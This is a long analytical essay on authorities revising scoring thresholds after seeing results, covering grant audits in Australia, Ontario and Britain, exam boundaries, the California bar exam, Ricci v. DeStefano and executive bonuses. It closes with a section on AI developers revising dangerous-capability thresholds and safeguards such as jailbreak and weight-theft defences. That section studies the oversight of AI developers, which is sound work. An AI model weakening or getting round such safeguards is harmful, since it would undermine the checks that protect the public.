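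Suppose the payroll council had announced that councillors could pick any bidder, whatever the scores. Choosing the incumbent, which scored 68, would then break no rule. An auditor would still look for a document, written at the time of the decision, explaining what the incumbent offered that the scores didn't reflect. Without one, the auditor couldn't conclude that the choice was wrong, but the council couldn't justify it, and the rival would learn nothing to help it bid better next time.

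Auditors can also see far more than a losing applicant can. For the Australian National Audit Office's *Award of Funding under the Community Sport Infrastructure Program* (2020), auditors read internal emails and spreadsheets and used their legal powers to take evidence, including sworn testimony, from two people who had worked in the minister's office.

### Sports grants in Australia

The programme paid for changing rooms, floodlights and similar improvements at local sports grounds. In August 2018 Sport Australia, the government agency that ran it, published three criteria: community participation (50%), community need (25%), and project design and delivery (25%). A panel would recommend projects, the agency's board would endorse them, and the Minister for Sport, then Bridget McKenzie, would decide. The agency received 2,056 applications totalling A$397 million. Between December 2018 and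 April 2019 the minister awarded A$100 million to 684 projects in three rounds.

Five days after applications closed, the minister's office asked for details of every application. On 8 November, the day before the panel met, it obtained a spreadsheet with the draft scores. Staff added a column for "electorate status" and coloured each entry by the party that held the seat. By 20 November they had a list of proposed winners that gave priority to "marginal" seats held by the governing Coalition and to seats that the Coalition was "targeting" at the 2019 election, although neither factor was a published criterion.

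The office did use the scores, and it dropped projects that scored below 60, but it was more generous to marginal and targeted seats. Only 52 of the 114 projects it proposed to fund in those seats had scored 80 or more, compared with 68 of the 82 in other seats. In effect, the office had set a lower threshold for marginal and targeted seats after seeing the results.

The gap between Sport Australia's choices and the minister's grew with each round.

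| Round | Projects on Sport Australia's own list | Projects approved | Approved but not on that list |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 426 | 224 | 91 (41%) |
| February 2019 | 204 | 232 | 162 (70%) |
| April 2019 | 245 | 228 | 167 (73%) |

The official paperwork for the first round hid most of this. Before Sport Australia had sent the minister its board's list of 426 projects, her office sent the agency a list of the projects she had approved. Sport Australia then based its formal recommendation for 221 projects on her office's list, without mentioning that its board had endorsed a different one. The minister approved only nine projects (4%) that were not in that recommendation, but 91 that were not on the board's list.

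In March 2019, six months after the deadline, the minister's office also had Sport Australia assess five new applications and four amended ones. The office relied on a clause in the guidelines that allowed other projects to address "emerging issues". Sport Australia asked what the issues were and objected that it had been telling other clubs and members of parliament that the programme was closed. One of the nine had originally scored 92. The other eight scored between 40 and 71, and the auditors found nothing in them that reflected an emerging issue. The minister funded all nine, although higher-scoring applications from the original competition were still unfunded.

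Sport Australia had departed from the guidelines too. It ranked small, medium and large projects separately, so in its first proposed list a small project needed 61.5 marks and a large one 87.5. It did this because the minister's office wanted 400 to 500 grants, and funding projects by score alone would have used up the first round's money after 137. Helping more clubs is a respectable aim, but applicants for large grants could have asked for less if they had known about it. Sport Australia also planned to limit each organisation to one grant, a rule it had not published.

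The audit's best-known finding is that 417 of the 684 successful projects (61%) scored below 74, the mark at which the money would have run out if the minister had followed the scores. The scoring was less exact than that figure suggests. Sport Australia had planned for three people to assess each application, but nearly half had only one assessor and none had three. It also skipped the planned check on cases where assessors disagreed widely. A project scoring 73 was therefore hard to distinguish from one scoring 75, and a minister could reasonably have chosen either. The choice is much harder to explain when a project scoring 40 won funding and one scoring 98, for A$44,909 to make a skating venue's toilets accessible, got nothing in any round.

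The political priorities don't fully explain the choices either. Seven unsuccessful applications scored 90 or more, and five of those were in marginal or targeted seats, which should have given them an advantage. Gender equality was another stated focus of the programme, but applications that promised to address it succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 35% for the others. Sport Australia didn't know why applications had been rejected, so it couldn't give the unsuccessful applicants reasons when it wrote to them.

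The minister's chief of staff told the auditors that the programme needed support across Parliament, so the office had wanted a spread of projects that people would see as fair. The office had also been "sensitive to the accusations of pork barreling", or spending public money to win votes, and had tried not to favour the minister's own party. Both statements could be true, since a list of projects can be balanced between parties and states and still favour the seats that matter most in an election. Marginal and targeted seats accounted for 36% of the money requested and 47% of the money awarded in the first round.

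The auditors concluded that there was "distribution bias". Their evidence was stronger than what a losing bidder usually has, because the minister's staff had written the preference down and the auditors did not need to infer it from the results.

Australia's general rules on grants would have required the minister to record the basis for her approvals, but they did not apply because Sport Australia is a separate legal body. Nobody therefore had a legal duty to write down her reasons. However, the auditors could find no legal authority for the minister to approve the grants, since Parliament had given that power to Sport Australia and she had never formally directed the agency to follow her decisions.

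Sport Australia accepted the three recommendations addressed to it. The fourth was that the government should extend the grant rules to any minister who makes decisions for a body like Sport Australia, and the finance department only "noted" it. Richard Colbeck gave the government's public reply in *ANAO report into the Community Sport Infrastructure program*, acknowledging the recommendations and promising action.

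### Training grants in Ontario

Ontario's Auditor General found that the process for awarding provincial training funds complied with provincial policy but was unfair. The auditor's report, *Skills Development Fund Training Stream* (2025), examined a programme that gave more than C$1.3 billion to employers, unions and training providers over five rounds from 2021. Staff at the labour ministry scored each application out of 100 against published criteria and ranked it High (73 or more), Medium, Low or Poor. The minister's office then decided which applicants to fund and how much each would get.

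| Rank | Applications | Funded | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,135 | 465 | 41% |
| Medium | 825 | 267 | 32% |
| Low | 1,065 | 281 | 26% |
| Poor | 52 | 1 | 2% |

If the office had chosen at random from these applications, about 374 of the winners would have come from the High group. It chose 465 from that group, so the scores had some influence, but not much. The 549 lower-ranked winners received C$742 million, or 56% of the money, while 670 High-ranked applications received nothing.

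In the first two rounds, the minister's office made 388 choices worth C$479 million and gave ministry staff no written reason for any of them. From the third round on, it gave reasons for 91% of its choices, though some of the reasons were wrong. In the fifth round, it justified five choices by saying staff had ranked them High, when staff had ranked them all Medium or Low.

Other reasons didn't address the weaknesses that evaluators had found. One organisation wanted C$6 million to train young people in subjects including management and marketing. The ministry's evaluator gave it 47%, noting that it had no governing board, no experience of handling public money and an inflated budget. The minister's office awarded it C$4 million, a larger award than 95% of the winners in that round received, and said that the contract could deal with the risks. The office didn't explain how a contract would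 make up for the missing board. The project later missed targets and failed to meet monitoring requirements.

A defender of the minister could say that scoring systems miss things and that an experienced office may spot a good project with a poor application. There was at least one such case. An applicant who wanted money to train a single person, himself, scored 41% and went on to meet all 12 of his targets. But if the office had generally been good at finding hidden merit, its low-ranked choices should have done about as well as the high-ranked ones. The auditor compared 540 completed projects from the first four rounds and found that they did worse on all three measures:

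| Share of target achieved | High-ranked projects | Low-ranked projects |
|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 98% | 70% |
| People who completed the training | 90% | 71% |
| Unemployed people in work within 60 days | 68% | 51% |

This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that the scores were worth following. The ministry's analysis of the first two rounds had found no significant relationship between rank and results. The auditor added up results across projects, so large projects count for more than small ones. The ministry also negotiated most targets separately with each applicant, so some projects may have looked successful because their targets were low.

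The auditor also compared the weightings with project results. After the first round, the ministry cut the weighting for an applicant's organisational capacity from 25% to 13% and gave 12% to a new criterion, innovation. It published the new weightings in the next round's guidelines, so applicants could respond to them and this was not a late revision. But the change may have been a mistake. In a sample of 83 projects, those that scored well on capacity reached 80% of their employment target, against 37% for those that scored badly. Projects that scored well on innovation reached only 34%, against 74% for those that scored badly. Each group had only about 27 projects, so the exact figures are unreliable.

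The auditor recommended that the ministry study which criteria predict success and change the weightings for later rounds accordingly. This also changes the criteria after the results are known, but it is fair to applicants because the results come from finished projects and the new weightings apply only to people who haven't applied yet.

The auditor also found that the applicants behind 64 winning low- and medium-ranked applications, which received C$126 million, had hired registered lobbyists to approach the ministry or the minister. The same was true of 39 high-ranked winners, which received C$58 million. About 12% of the lower-ranked winners and 8% of the high-ranked ones had lobbyists, a small difference. The figures leave out applicants who hired lobbyists and lost, so they can't show whether lobbying worked. The auditor claimed only that choosing lower-scoring applicants who had lobbyists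 can create an appearance of preferential treatment. Written reasons for the choices might have dispelled that appearance, but there were none for the first two rounds.

The guidelines for every round had told applicants that the ministry had sole discretion over whom to fund, and the province's rules on such payments allowed this. The auditor therefore accepted that the selection complied with policy, but still concluded that it was "not fair, transparent or accountable". This criticism seems to fall within an auditor's job, even though ministers answer to voters and the rules let them depart from the scores. Voters can't hold a minister to account for reasons they never hear, and an applicant who reads a list of weightings that add up to 100% will naturally assume that the total decides who wins, whatever the guidelines say about discretion.

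The ministry agreed with all four recommendations, including one to choose future winners from the highest-scoring applications. Its written response did not promise to do this, but said that staff would keep advising the minister's office and that the office would keep giving reasons for its selections. Following the rules had not protected the programme's reputation. Opposition parties called for the dismissal of the labour minister, David Piccini, whom Global News described as unrepentant.

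### A new rule in the Levelling Up Fund

The British case is closer to a strict example of late revision, because ministers added a rule that decided the outcome of particular bids. Councils competed for money from the Levelling Up Fund, a £4.8 billion programme for transport, town centres and culture. In the first round, in October 2021, the government gave £1.7 billion to 105 bids. In the second, 309 local authorities bid in August 2022. According to the National Audit Office's *Levelling up funding to local government* (2023), while officials were assessing those bids, ministers decided that first-round winners in England, Scotland and Wales could not win again. By then 55 first-round winners had already bid, nearly a fifth of the 309 authorities.

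The government had helped to pay for some of this wasted work. It gave £125,000 to each authority in Scotland and Wales, and to each English authority it considered most in need, to develop bids. It made the first payments after the first round had closed, and said the money was for later rounds. Any Scottish or Welsh council among the 55 had therefore received public money to prepare a bid that ministers then ruled out.

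According to Civil Service World, an official told MPs that the fund had received more than 500 applications and that excluding earlier winners followed from its prospectus. The prospectus had said that ministers would consider previous government investment in an area and the spread of projects across the country. Meg Hillier, who chaired the Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that examines government spending, objected that ministers had decided on the exclusion only after the bids were in.

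The official's account, that ministers had interpreted a published rule rather than made a new one, is hard to accept. A council that read the prospectus could expect an earlier grant to count against its bid, but not to rule it out regardless of quality. Most of the 55 would presumably not have bid if they had known about the rule.

None of this shows that ministers were biased. The rule applied to every authority in Great Britain, and spreading money around is an ordinary political aim. If ministers had announced the same rule before the second round opened, probably few people would have been suspicious. The National Audit Office did not review the decisions about who got the money, so its findings leave open whether the rule also served anyone's interests.

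What had happened in the first round made MPs more suspicious. Local Government Lawyer's *MPs sharply criticise Government approach to awarding Levelling Up funds* reported the Public Accounts Committee's finding that the department had settled the principles for awarding the money only after ministers knew the names and scores of the shortlisted bidders. The committee said the department had "past form", because the committee had already criticised the selection of towns for an earlier fund as not impartial. In its later report, *Levelling up funding to local government* (2024), the committee complained that the department had changed the rules "as it went along" (quoted in Local Government Lawyer).

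For the third round, the government changed the method again. Instead of inviting new bids, it gave about £1 billion to 55 projects that had lost in the second round. In its formal assessment of the plan, the department explained that many good bids were still unfunded and that this would spare councils the work of applying again (DLUHC, 2023). This was a sensible answer to the complaint about wasted effort, but it meant that the department chose the method after it had received and assessed the bids, and that a council with a better idea since 2022 could not submit it.

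### What a good file contains

All three audits criticise how ministers made their choices, but the Australian and Ontario audits were fairly positive about the officials' scoring. Ontario's auditor checked 125 funded applications and found that staff had scored them reasonably and added up the marks correctly. The Australian auditors called Sport Australia's assessment records "largely adequate". For each application, the agency had kept a form showing whether the applicant was eligible, the score on every part of each criterion, and how the published weightings turned those scores into a total. It also had minutes and notes of the panel's meeting.

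With these records, an outsider could work out what the result would have been under the published rules. The auditors used them to show that the money would have run out at 74 marks and to identify which projects had missed out on funding because of the minister's changes. If Sport Australia had kept only a list of winners, its records would not have shown those changes.

The records mainly lacked a reason for each score. For example, a record might show that a project got two marks out of five for community need, but not why. Sport Australia has since changed its software so that assessors can't submit a score without an explanation.

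A minister who departs from the scores needs a similar record. The Australian National Audit Office advised that where guidelines allow other factors, officials should record what those factors were and how they affected each application. For example, a minister might note that regions with no indoor courts would get priority, and that this moved a project that scored 71 above one that scored 78. The losing applicant could then dispute the priority or check whether it was applied to everyone. If the minister recorded only "a better spread of projects", the applicant could not make that check, because that reason could justify almost any list.

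Ontario's experience suggests that requiring a written reason is not enough unless somebody checks it. When the minister's office claimed that five lower-ranked applications had been ranked High, ministry staff had the correct ranks and could have pointed out the mistake. The auditor recommended that staff question reasons that look inaccurate or that conflict with their own evaluation. This may be difficult, because civil servants would have to challenge the people they work for. Sport Australia raised concerns about the nine late applications, but the minister approved them anyway.

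### Why these programmes came under scrutiny

In all three countries, the published guidance gave ministers some discretion. Ministers or their staff learned who had applied, and how well some applicants had scored, before deciding how to use that discretion. Applicants heard about the extra considerations afterwards, if at all. The cases differ much more in how strong the evidence of bias is. In Australia, there was a written plan to favour certain seats. In Ontario, hundreds of choices were unexplained, which gave people grounds for suspicion but did not establish a motive. In Britain, a rule was badly timed but had a plausible purpose.

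These cases can't show how often ministers override scores, because auditors don't choose programmes at random. The Australian audit followed a request from an opposition politician after a Liberal candidate who was not a member of parliament presented a bowling club with a cheque for A$127,373 from the programme. The candidate was standing in a seat on the "targeted" list. The auditors went ahead mainly because the usual grant rules did not cover Sport Australia. That gap also made problems more likely than in an ordinary programme.

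Ontario's auditor looked briefly at programmes that nobody had complained about. Officials choose the winners of similar schemes in Alberta, British Columbia, Manitoba, and Newfoundland and Labrador, and in some of the Ontario ministry's own programmes. The minister's office chooses them in two other ministry programmes, as it did for the skills fund, but the auditor did not report how often it departs from the scores in those two. Finding out how common the practice is would require an audit of randomly selected grant programmes. The sample would need to include programmes where officials decide, because Sport Australia's separate rankings show that officials also change the rules after seeing the scores.

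## When do exam bodies and employers change the standard after a test?

The grant programmes came under suspicion partly because ministers knew the scores before they decided how to use them. Exam boards in England also wait for the marks before deciding what counts as an A, yet hardly anyone accuses them of favouritism. They wait because they write new papers every year. *Grade boundaries*, published by the exam board AQA, explains that nobody can tell how hard students found a paper until after the marking. If a board fixed the mark for an A at 70 and the paper turned out unusually hard, students would get lower grades than equally able students in other years.

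### How examiners set a boundary

An exam body can set its standard by expert judgement, by statistics or by both. In the Angoff method, a panel of judges imagines a borderline candidate, who is only just good enough to pass. Each judge estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly, and the sum of those estimates is that judge's pass mark. For example, estimates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 on a five-question test give a pass mark of 3 out of 5. The exam body then averages the judges' marks. A panel can do this before anyone sits the test, but its idea of a borderline candidate may be unrealistic.

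Equating uses statistics to adjust for differences in difficulty between papers, so that the same standard of work earns the same result on each. For A levels, which students usually take at 18, exam boards start from students' GCSE results from two years earlier. Ofqual, the exams regulator, tells boards in *Summer 2025 data exchange procedures in England* to predict A level results from the relationship between GCSE and A level results in an earlier year.

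In an invented example, 40% of students with strong GCSEs got an A last year, and so did 10% of the others.

| | Strong GCSEs | Other students | As |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 300 | 700 | 120 + 70 = 190 |
| This year (predicted) | 400 | 600 | 160 + 60 = 220 |

Last year's boundary for an A was 70. This year 190 students score at least 68, and 220 score at least 66. A boundary of 68 would give As to the same share of students as last year, but this year's students are stronger, so the board starts from 66.

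Senior examiners then read scripts on and around that mark and compare them with last year's scripts at the old boundary, according to Ofqual's *Message to school and college leaders*. Their judgement matters because better teaching can look like an easier paper in the statistics. If teaching improved this year, more students would reach 66 than expected from their GCSE results. The calculation alone would then raise the boundary, and students' grades would not reflect the improvement.

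Ofqual (2026) says there is no quota for any grade. In the example, though, a board that wanted to award 260 As would have to explain why it was departing from the predicted 220. Ofqual's *Reviewing GCSE, AS, A level and Level 3 Project outcome data* asks for "compelling" evidence if a board thinks the work at the predicted boundary doesn't match last year's standard. The predictions therefore probably have considerable influence. Schools Week's *Inside the exams factory* describes the difference between keeping standards steady and keeping the share of grades steady as a point of dispute.

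Examiners know the marks when they set a grade boundary, as the payroll panel did, but they mark anonymised scripts and follow a procedure that Ofqual lays down beforehand. They set one boundary for everyone who took the paper, rather than choosing among named people. Unlike the payroll rival, students know that the boundary will move, so none of them prepares to score exactly 70.

A board could still gain from setting generous grade boundaries, since boards compete for schools' business. This may be one reason they must send their proposed boundaries to Ofqual. The payroll panel could not have used the same method, because it had too few bids to tell whether the pass mark was too high or the bids were too weak.

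### The California bar exam

In February 2025, the State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers, replaced the national multiple-choice test in its entrance exam with its own questions. Nearly two-thirds of candidates sat the exam remotely. The State Bar's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score* describes a survey in which 79% of respondents reported a delay between typing and seeing the letters appear, and more than half said the system had crashed or frozen during the multiple-choice section.

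The State Bar had always planned to set a new pass mark after the exam, because its old one depended on the national test. It ended up with three very different proposals:

| Who proposed it | Multiple choice (out of 171) | Written (out of 700) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels of lawyers and law teachers | 129 | 518 | 647 |
| The State Bar's psychometrician | 120 | 440 | 560 |
| The Committee of Bar Examiners | 114 | 420 | 534 |

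For the multiple-choice section, the panel judged how well a minimally competent lawyer should do on each question, much as in the Angoff method. The panels' standard for the written section was so high that only 1.8% of candidates would have met it. The psychometrician, Dr Buckendahl, instead looked for pass marks that would give pass rates similar to those of earlier February exams. The committee then lowered the pass mark by another 26 points to compensate for the disruption.

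Those 26 points were two standard errors of measurement. A standard error of measurement is the typical gap, due to chance, between a candidate's score and their true level. If the errors follow a bell curve, a candidate whose true level was exactly 560 had a 50% chance of passing under Buckendahl's mark and about a 98% chance under the committee's. But the committee's mark also raised the chance of passing from about 2% to 50% for a candidate whose true level was 534.

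A standard error measures ordinary luck, so it can't be used to estimate how many points a candidate lost to a crash. After software trouble in 2021, the State Bar adjusted only the affected candidates' scores, using their results on other questions. In 2025 its records of who had been affected were too inconsistent for that, so it lowered the pass mark for everyone, including people whose computers had worked. The average written score that year was also about ten points higher than in 2023 or 2024. Candidates might have scored even higher without the crashes, and the questions were different, but the higher average hardly supports such a large reduction.

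The State Bar also decided which questions to count after seeing the answers. It dropped 29 of the 200, including 17 that weaker candidates were more likely to get right than stronger ones. It had planned to drop 25 anyway. ACS Ventures, the consultancy that analysed the questions, had also drafted some of them using ChatGPT. The State Bar dropped six of ACS's 29 questions (21%), compared with 13% of the others, so there is no obvious sign that the firm protected its own work. But the State Bar disclosed the use of AI only in April, and Daily Journal's *State Bar used AI to write exam questions, suggests lower pass score* (2025) reported an outcry from academics and candidates.

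California's Supreme Court approved the pass mark of 534 on 2 May and also let the State Bar estimate scores for answers that some candidates had left blank. The State Bar's *State Bar Announces February 2025 Bar Exam Results* reports that 55.9% passed, the highest rate for a spring exam since 1965. Among first-time candidates the rate was 62.1%, whereas Buckendahl had been aiming for about 45%. The court approved further scoring changes in June, and another 230 people passed, according to *California Bar Exam Score Changes Push 230 Takers Over Passing Line*.

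Some of the State Bar's trustees worried that passing so many people could weaken its protection of the public. Bloomberg Law's *Over 200 More California Bar Takers to Pass After New Adjustment* reported that Tom Umberg, a state senator, called the pass rate a "huge deviation". Candidates with disabilities complained that the State Bar had failed to provide the arrangements they needed.

The State Bar had run the exam badly and candidates were suing, so there were grounds to suspect that it wanted a high pass rate. However, its request to the court listed the higher pass marks it had rejected and explained why it wanted a lower one, and a separate body made the final decision. The State Bar also limited the new pass mark to this exam, and the court ordered it to return to the national test in July.

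The change was easier to accept because the number of licences isn't limited, so one candidate's pass didn't take a place from another. If the new mark was too low, future clients were the most likely to suffer, and they had no part in the dispute.

### New Haven's promotion exams

Promotions are limited, so discarding a test hurts the people who did well. The US Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned exams that 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took in 2003 to become lieutenants or captains. A written test counted for 60% of the score and an oral test for 40%, as the city's contract with the firefighters' union required. Of the 19 candidates who scored well enough for the posts then vacant, 17 were white, two were Hispanic and none was black.

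Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it didn't. After five public meetings, the city's Civil Service Board split two to two, so the results didn't count. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, seventeen white and one Hispanic, then sued.

American law forbids employers to treat people differently because of race. It also forbids any test that disadvantages one race, unless it is relevant to the job and the employer hasn't refused an equally good but less discriminatory alternative. New Haven argued that using the results would have broken the second rule, but the Court held, by five votes to four, that discarding them had broken the first.

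Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that an employer could discard a test for this reason only if it had a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for discrimination. The pass rates justified a careful look at the exams. For lieutenant, 58% of white candidates had passed, compared with 32% of black and 20% of Hispanic candidates. But Kennedy found no strong evidence that the exams were irrelevant to the job. The company that wrote them had interviewed officers and accompanied them on duty, and the city had never asked for the technical report it was entitled to under its contract.

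The city also pointed out that weighting the written test at 30% and the oral test at 70% would have let it consider three black candidates for the vacant posts. Kennedy answered that nobody had shown the original weighting to be arbitrary or the alternative to be equally good. Changing the weighting after seeing the scores could also have violated a separate ban on altering test scores because of race.

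Employers have much more freedom before a test than after it. Kennedy accepted that, before the test, they may consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair chance. Once employers have announced the criteria and candidates have prepared, the candidates have legitimate expectations. Frank Ricci, who is dyslexic, told the board that he had studied 8 to 13 hours a day and spent more than $1,000 on study materials and on paying a neighbour to record them.

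Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting with three colleagues, thought the city needed only "good cause" to believe it was vulnerable to a discrimination claim. She argued that the successful candidates had no right to promotion and that nobody else had been promoted in their place. She also doubted the 60/40 weighting, which came from a contract two decades old. The city hadn't seriously considered whether it picked out good fire officers. A witness had told the board that nearby Bridgeport gave the oral test more weight and that minorities then did better.

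In Ginsburg's view, an employer can discover that a test is bad from its lopsided results, and discarding it gives everyone another chance. Under the majority's rule, the results may prompt a search for faults, but the employer then needs evidence of a fault that doesn't depend on who won. The hospital document would be that kind of evidence in the payroll case. The majority's rule protects people who relied on the test, but it may force an employer to use a poor test because it can't prove quickly enough what is wrong with it. Ginsburg's "good cause" standard is easier to meet and therefore easier to abuse. New Haven relied heavily on a consultant who competed with the exam's designer, had not studied the exam in detail and later got work from the city.

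European procurement law is more lenient about starting again, since an authority can cancel a tender without an exceptional reason. Kennedy, by contrast, called discarding a test a "greater step" than rescoring it. This is partly because the city acted on the race of the people who had done well, and American law restricts decisions based on race even if everyone can take the next test.

Kennedy did not need to decide whether the city's fear of a lawsuit was sincere. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with him, thought a jury could find that the fear was a pretext for pleasing the mayor's political allies. Four days after the board's first meeting, an aide to the mayor reminded colleagues that the board was not yet against using the results, "so we can't go in and tell them that is our position". The night before the final vote, officials circulated two press releases, one for use if the board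 approved the results and the mayor overruled it. This is good evidence that the mayor's office had decided the outcome in advance. It is less clear whether the board had too, because its members swore that they had voted in good faith.

### Bonus targets in the pandemic

When a company's board lowers the chief executive's bonus target, it knows whom the change will help. Many boards had to decide whether to do this in 2020, when lockdowns made it impossible for some companies to meet targets set a few months earlier.

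Few companies changed bonuses at first. In the first half of the year, 502 companies in the Russell 3000, an index of American shares, disclosed changes to the pay of their chief executive or directors, according to a study reported in Mondaq's *How has the pandemic affected CEO pay*. Only 92 changed annual bonuses, and 44 of those reduced them (Mondaq's *ISS provides early guidance on changes to executive compensation related to COVID-19*). Many boards probably waited until they knew how the year had gone.

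Newell Brands, a consumer goods company, acted earlier. Compensation Advisory Partners' *As the Pandemic Continues, so do Executive Pay Actions* (2020) says the company split the year in two, judging the first half against the original budget and the second against newer forecasts. It also reduced the maximum bonus, so executives gave something up in return for easier targets. The report appeared in mid-July, so the company had kept the old target for the months whose results it could already see and changed it mainly for months still to come.

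Shareholders in American listed companies hold non-binding votes on executive pay, and early votes suggested that they didn't mind the pandemic-related changes much. The law firm Weil reviewed 42 large companies that held their meetings by the end of October 2020, 25 of which had disclosed such changes. Many of the 42 got about as much support as the year before, or more. But their financial years had ended between March and July, so the pandemic had affected only part of the year they were reporting on.

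Some companies faced more opposition in the next round. *Investor opposition to U.S. CEO pay at its highest ever* (DiNapoli, 2021) reported that by 24 May 2021 shareholders had rejected pay plans at 14 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, compared with 12 in all of 2020. The influential adviser Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) recommended approval in 89% of S&P 500 votes in 2020 but only 77% in 2021, according to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals.

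Most companies still won their votes easily, and opposition did not rise overall. *The COVID-19 Pandemic's Fleeting and Lasting Impact on Executive Compensation* reports that Russell 3000 companies lost 64 votes in 2021, or 2.8% of those held, and that support averaged 92.2%. Average support in 2020 was 90.5%, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

Shareholder opposition seems to have been concentrated on companies that raised payouts retrospectively. *COVID-19 Retrospective Adjustments to Incentive Plan Outcomes and the Shareholder Response*, by the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer, found that these companies got less support and lost shareholder votes more often than companies that made no adjustment. Low support was more common where boards had raised bonuses by more. This doesn't prove that the adjustments caused the opposition, because boards had most reason to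 raise bonuses where results were worst, and shareholders may have been voting on the results.

Boards that lowered targets argued that they needed to keep good managers motivated. Their case was reasonable, because meeting a target set in January 2020 might have depended more on the length of a lockdown than on the quality of management. A manager who kept a hotel chain's losses modest that year might have done better work than one who easily met the target in 2019.

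Critics answered that shareholders had also lost money, with no adjustment for their losses. Some investors told DiNapoli that changing the targets demoralised employees who had no such protection. These investors were guessing about employees, but their claim fits Greenberg's finding that factory workers stole more after a pay cut.

The study of Russell 3000 companies also tested whether boards correct for bad luck but not for good. Suppose an executive's bonus is £120,000 in lucky years and £80,000 in unlucky ones, and the two are equally common, so the average is £100,000. If the board raises the bonus to £100,000 in every unlucky year but doesn't reduce it in lucky ones, the average rises to £110,000 for the same work. An adjustment in 2020 is therefore easier to defend as a fair correction if the same board has also cut bonuses after a windfall.

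A board can avoid some of these arguments by deciding before the year starts to base part of the bonus on how the company performs against its rivals. The effects of a pandemic or a boom that hits them all then largely cancel out, as the difficulty of a hard paper does in equating. This works less well when the company has few close rivals or when bad luck affects only that company.

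## How have AI developers revised their dangerous-capability thresholds?

An AI developer that revises a dangerous-capability threshold is changing a test of its own product, often while it is finishing the next model. A board that lowers the chief executive's bonus target is at least judging somebody else. The payroll firm also wanted to reach 70, whereas a developer would usually prefer its model to fall short of the threshold, because reaching it means paying for safeguards or delaying a release.

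Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), for example, set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. A model with that ability needed safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which included defences against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards or an adequate stopgap in place, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. It would also treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was safely below it.

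A developer can therefore lighten its duty by moving the threshold, changing the test, asking less of the safeguards or softening the consequence.

| Revision | What changed | What the developer already knew | Direction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Self-replication no longer triggers safeguards; new threshold for AI research; less frequent tests with fewer fixed rules | It rated all its models below ASL-3 | Mixed, mostly looser | The first thresholds were provisional, and frequent testing crowded out better testing |
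| Google DeepMind 2, February 2025 | Self-replication dropped; deception and recommended security levels added | Order of events not established | Mixed | Better understanding of the risks |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | New weapons threshold; promise to define the next level's tests in advance dropped | Its next model might well need ASL-3 | Mixed | Simplicity |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Persuasion and self-replication no longer trigger safeguards | o3 was a day from release | Mostly looser | Focus on severe, measurable risks |
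| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers insiders who can reach the weights | Claude Opus 4 was eight days from release; order of events not established | Looser | Such theft adds little risk |
| Google DeepMind 3, September 2025 | Manipulation added; more checks on internal use | Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off an early warning for cyber attack | Tighter | Better understanding of the risks |
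| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Pledge to pause dropped; public risk reports added | It expected to reach higher thresholds fairly soon | Looser safeguards, tighter reporting | Rivals would not pause |
| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | AI research and novel-weapons thresholds redefined | Order of events not established | Mixed | Continual updating as it learns |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Rewrite announced; Astra then placed at "Critical" | Astra had come near the threshold | Tighter for Astra; order of events not established for the safeguards | The Hugging Face breach |

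### The 2024 rewrite

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. The company treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards, called ASL-3. In October 2024 it reduced this threshold to a checkpoint, which prompts more testing and preparation but doesn't trigger the safeguards. Anthropic said it had wanted a threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, but no longer thought self-replication at that level called for ASL-3.

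Of all the revisions, this one best fits the defence that early thresholds were guesses. Within the next six months, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also stopped treating self-replication as a trigger. The developers may all have learned the same thing, but each also stood to gain from having one fewer threshold, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Anthropic also tightened its policy by adding a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research, but it relaxed the testing rules. It had promised a full assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements, and extended this to six months because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than well. It also dropped its fixed amount of computing power for drawing out a model's abilities and its sixfold safety margin below the threshold. Instead, it promised to match the effort a real attacker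 might make and to give informal forecasts of how much the model might improve.

Anthropic said that methods go out of date and that nobody could yet say how large a margin was needed. This is believable, but an outsider can check whether a company left a sixfold margin and can't easily check whether it tried as hard as an attacker would. SaferAI, a French organisation that rates developers' risk management, called the rewrite a step backwards for roughly this reason. Its criticism applies well to the testing rules but less well to the self-replication threshold, because a precise rule isn't much use if it addresses the wrong danger.

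The most important change in the rewrite may have been in a footnote. The 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, points out that the second version broadened this clause. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. It didn't include the broader clause in its list of the most notable changes, and many readers went on treating the policy as an unconditional promise.

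### Eight days before Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it said there was a substantial chance that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. It then revised the framework twice before that model, Claude Opus 4, came out on 22 May.

The first of these revisions, version 2.1, took effect on 31 March. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme, and split the AI research threshold into two. It also dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. That commitment would have come due seven weeks later, when Opus 4 became the first model released under ASL-3. Anthropic said it dropped the commitment because thresholds don't fall neatly into levels. Version 2.1 described some abilities that would call for ASL-4, but left most of what ASL-4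 would require to "a future update".

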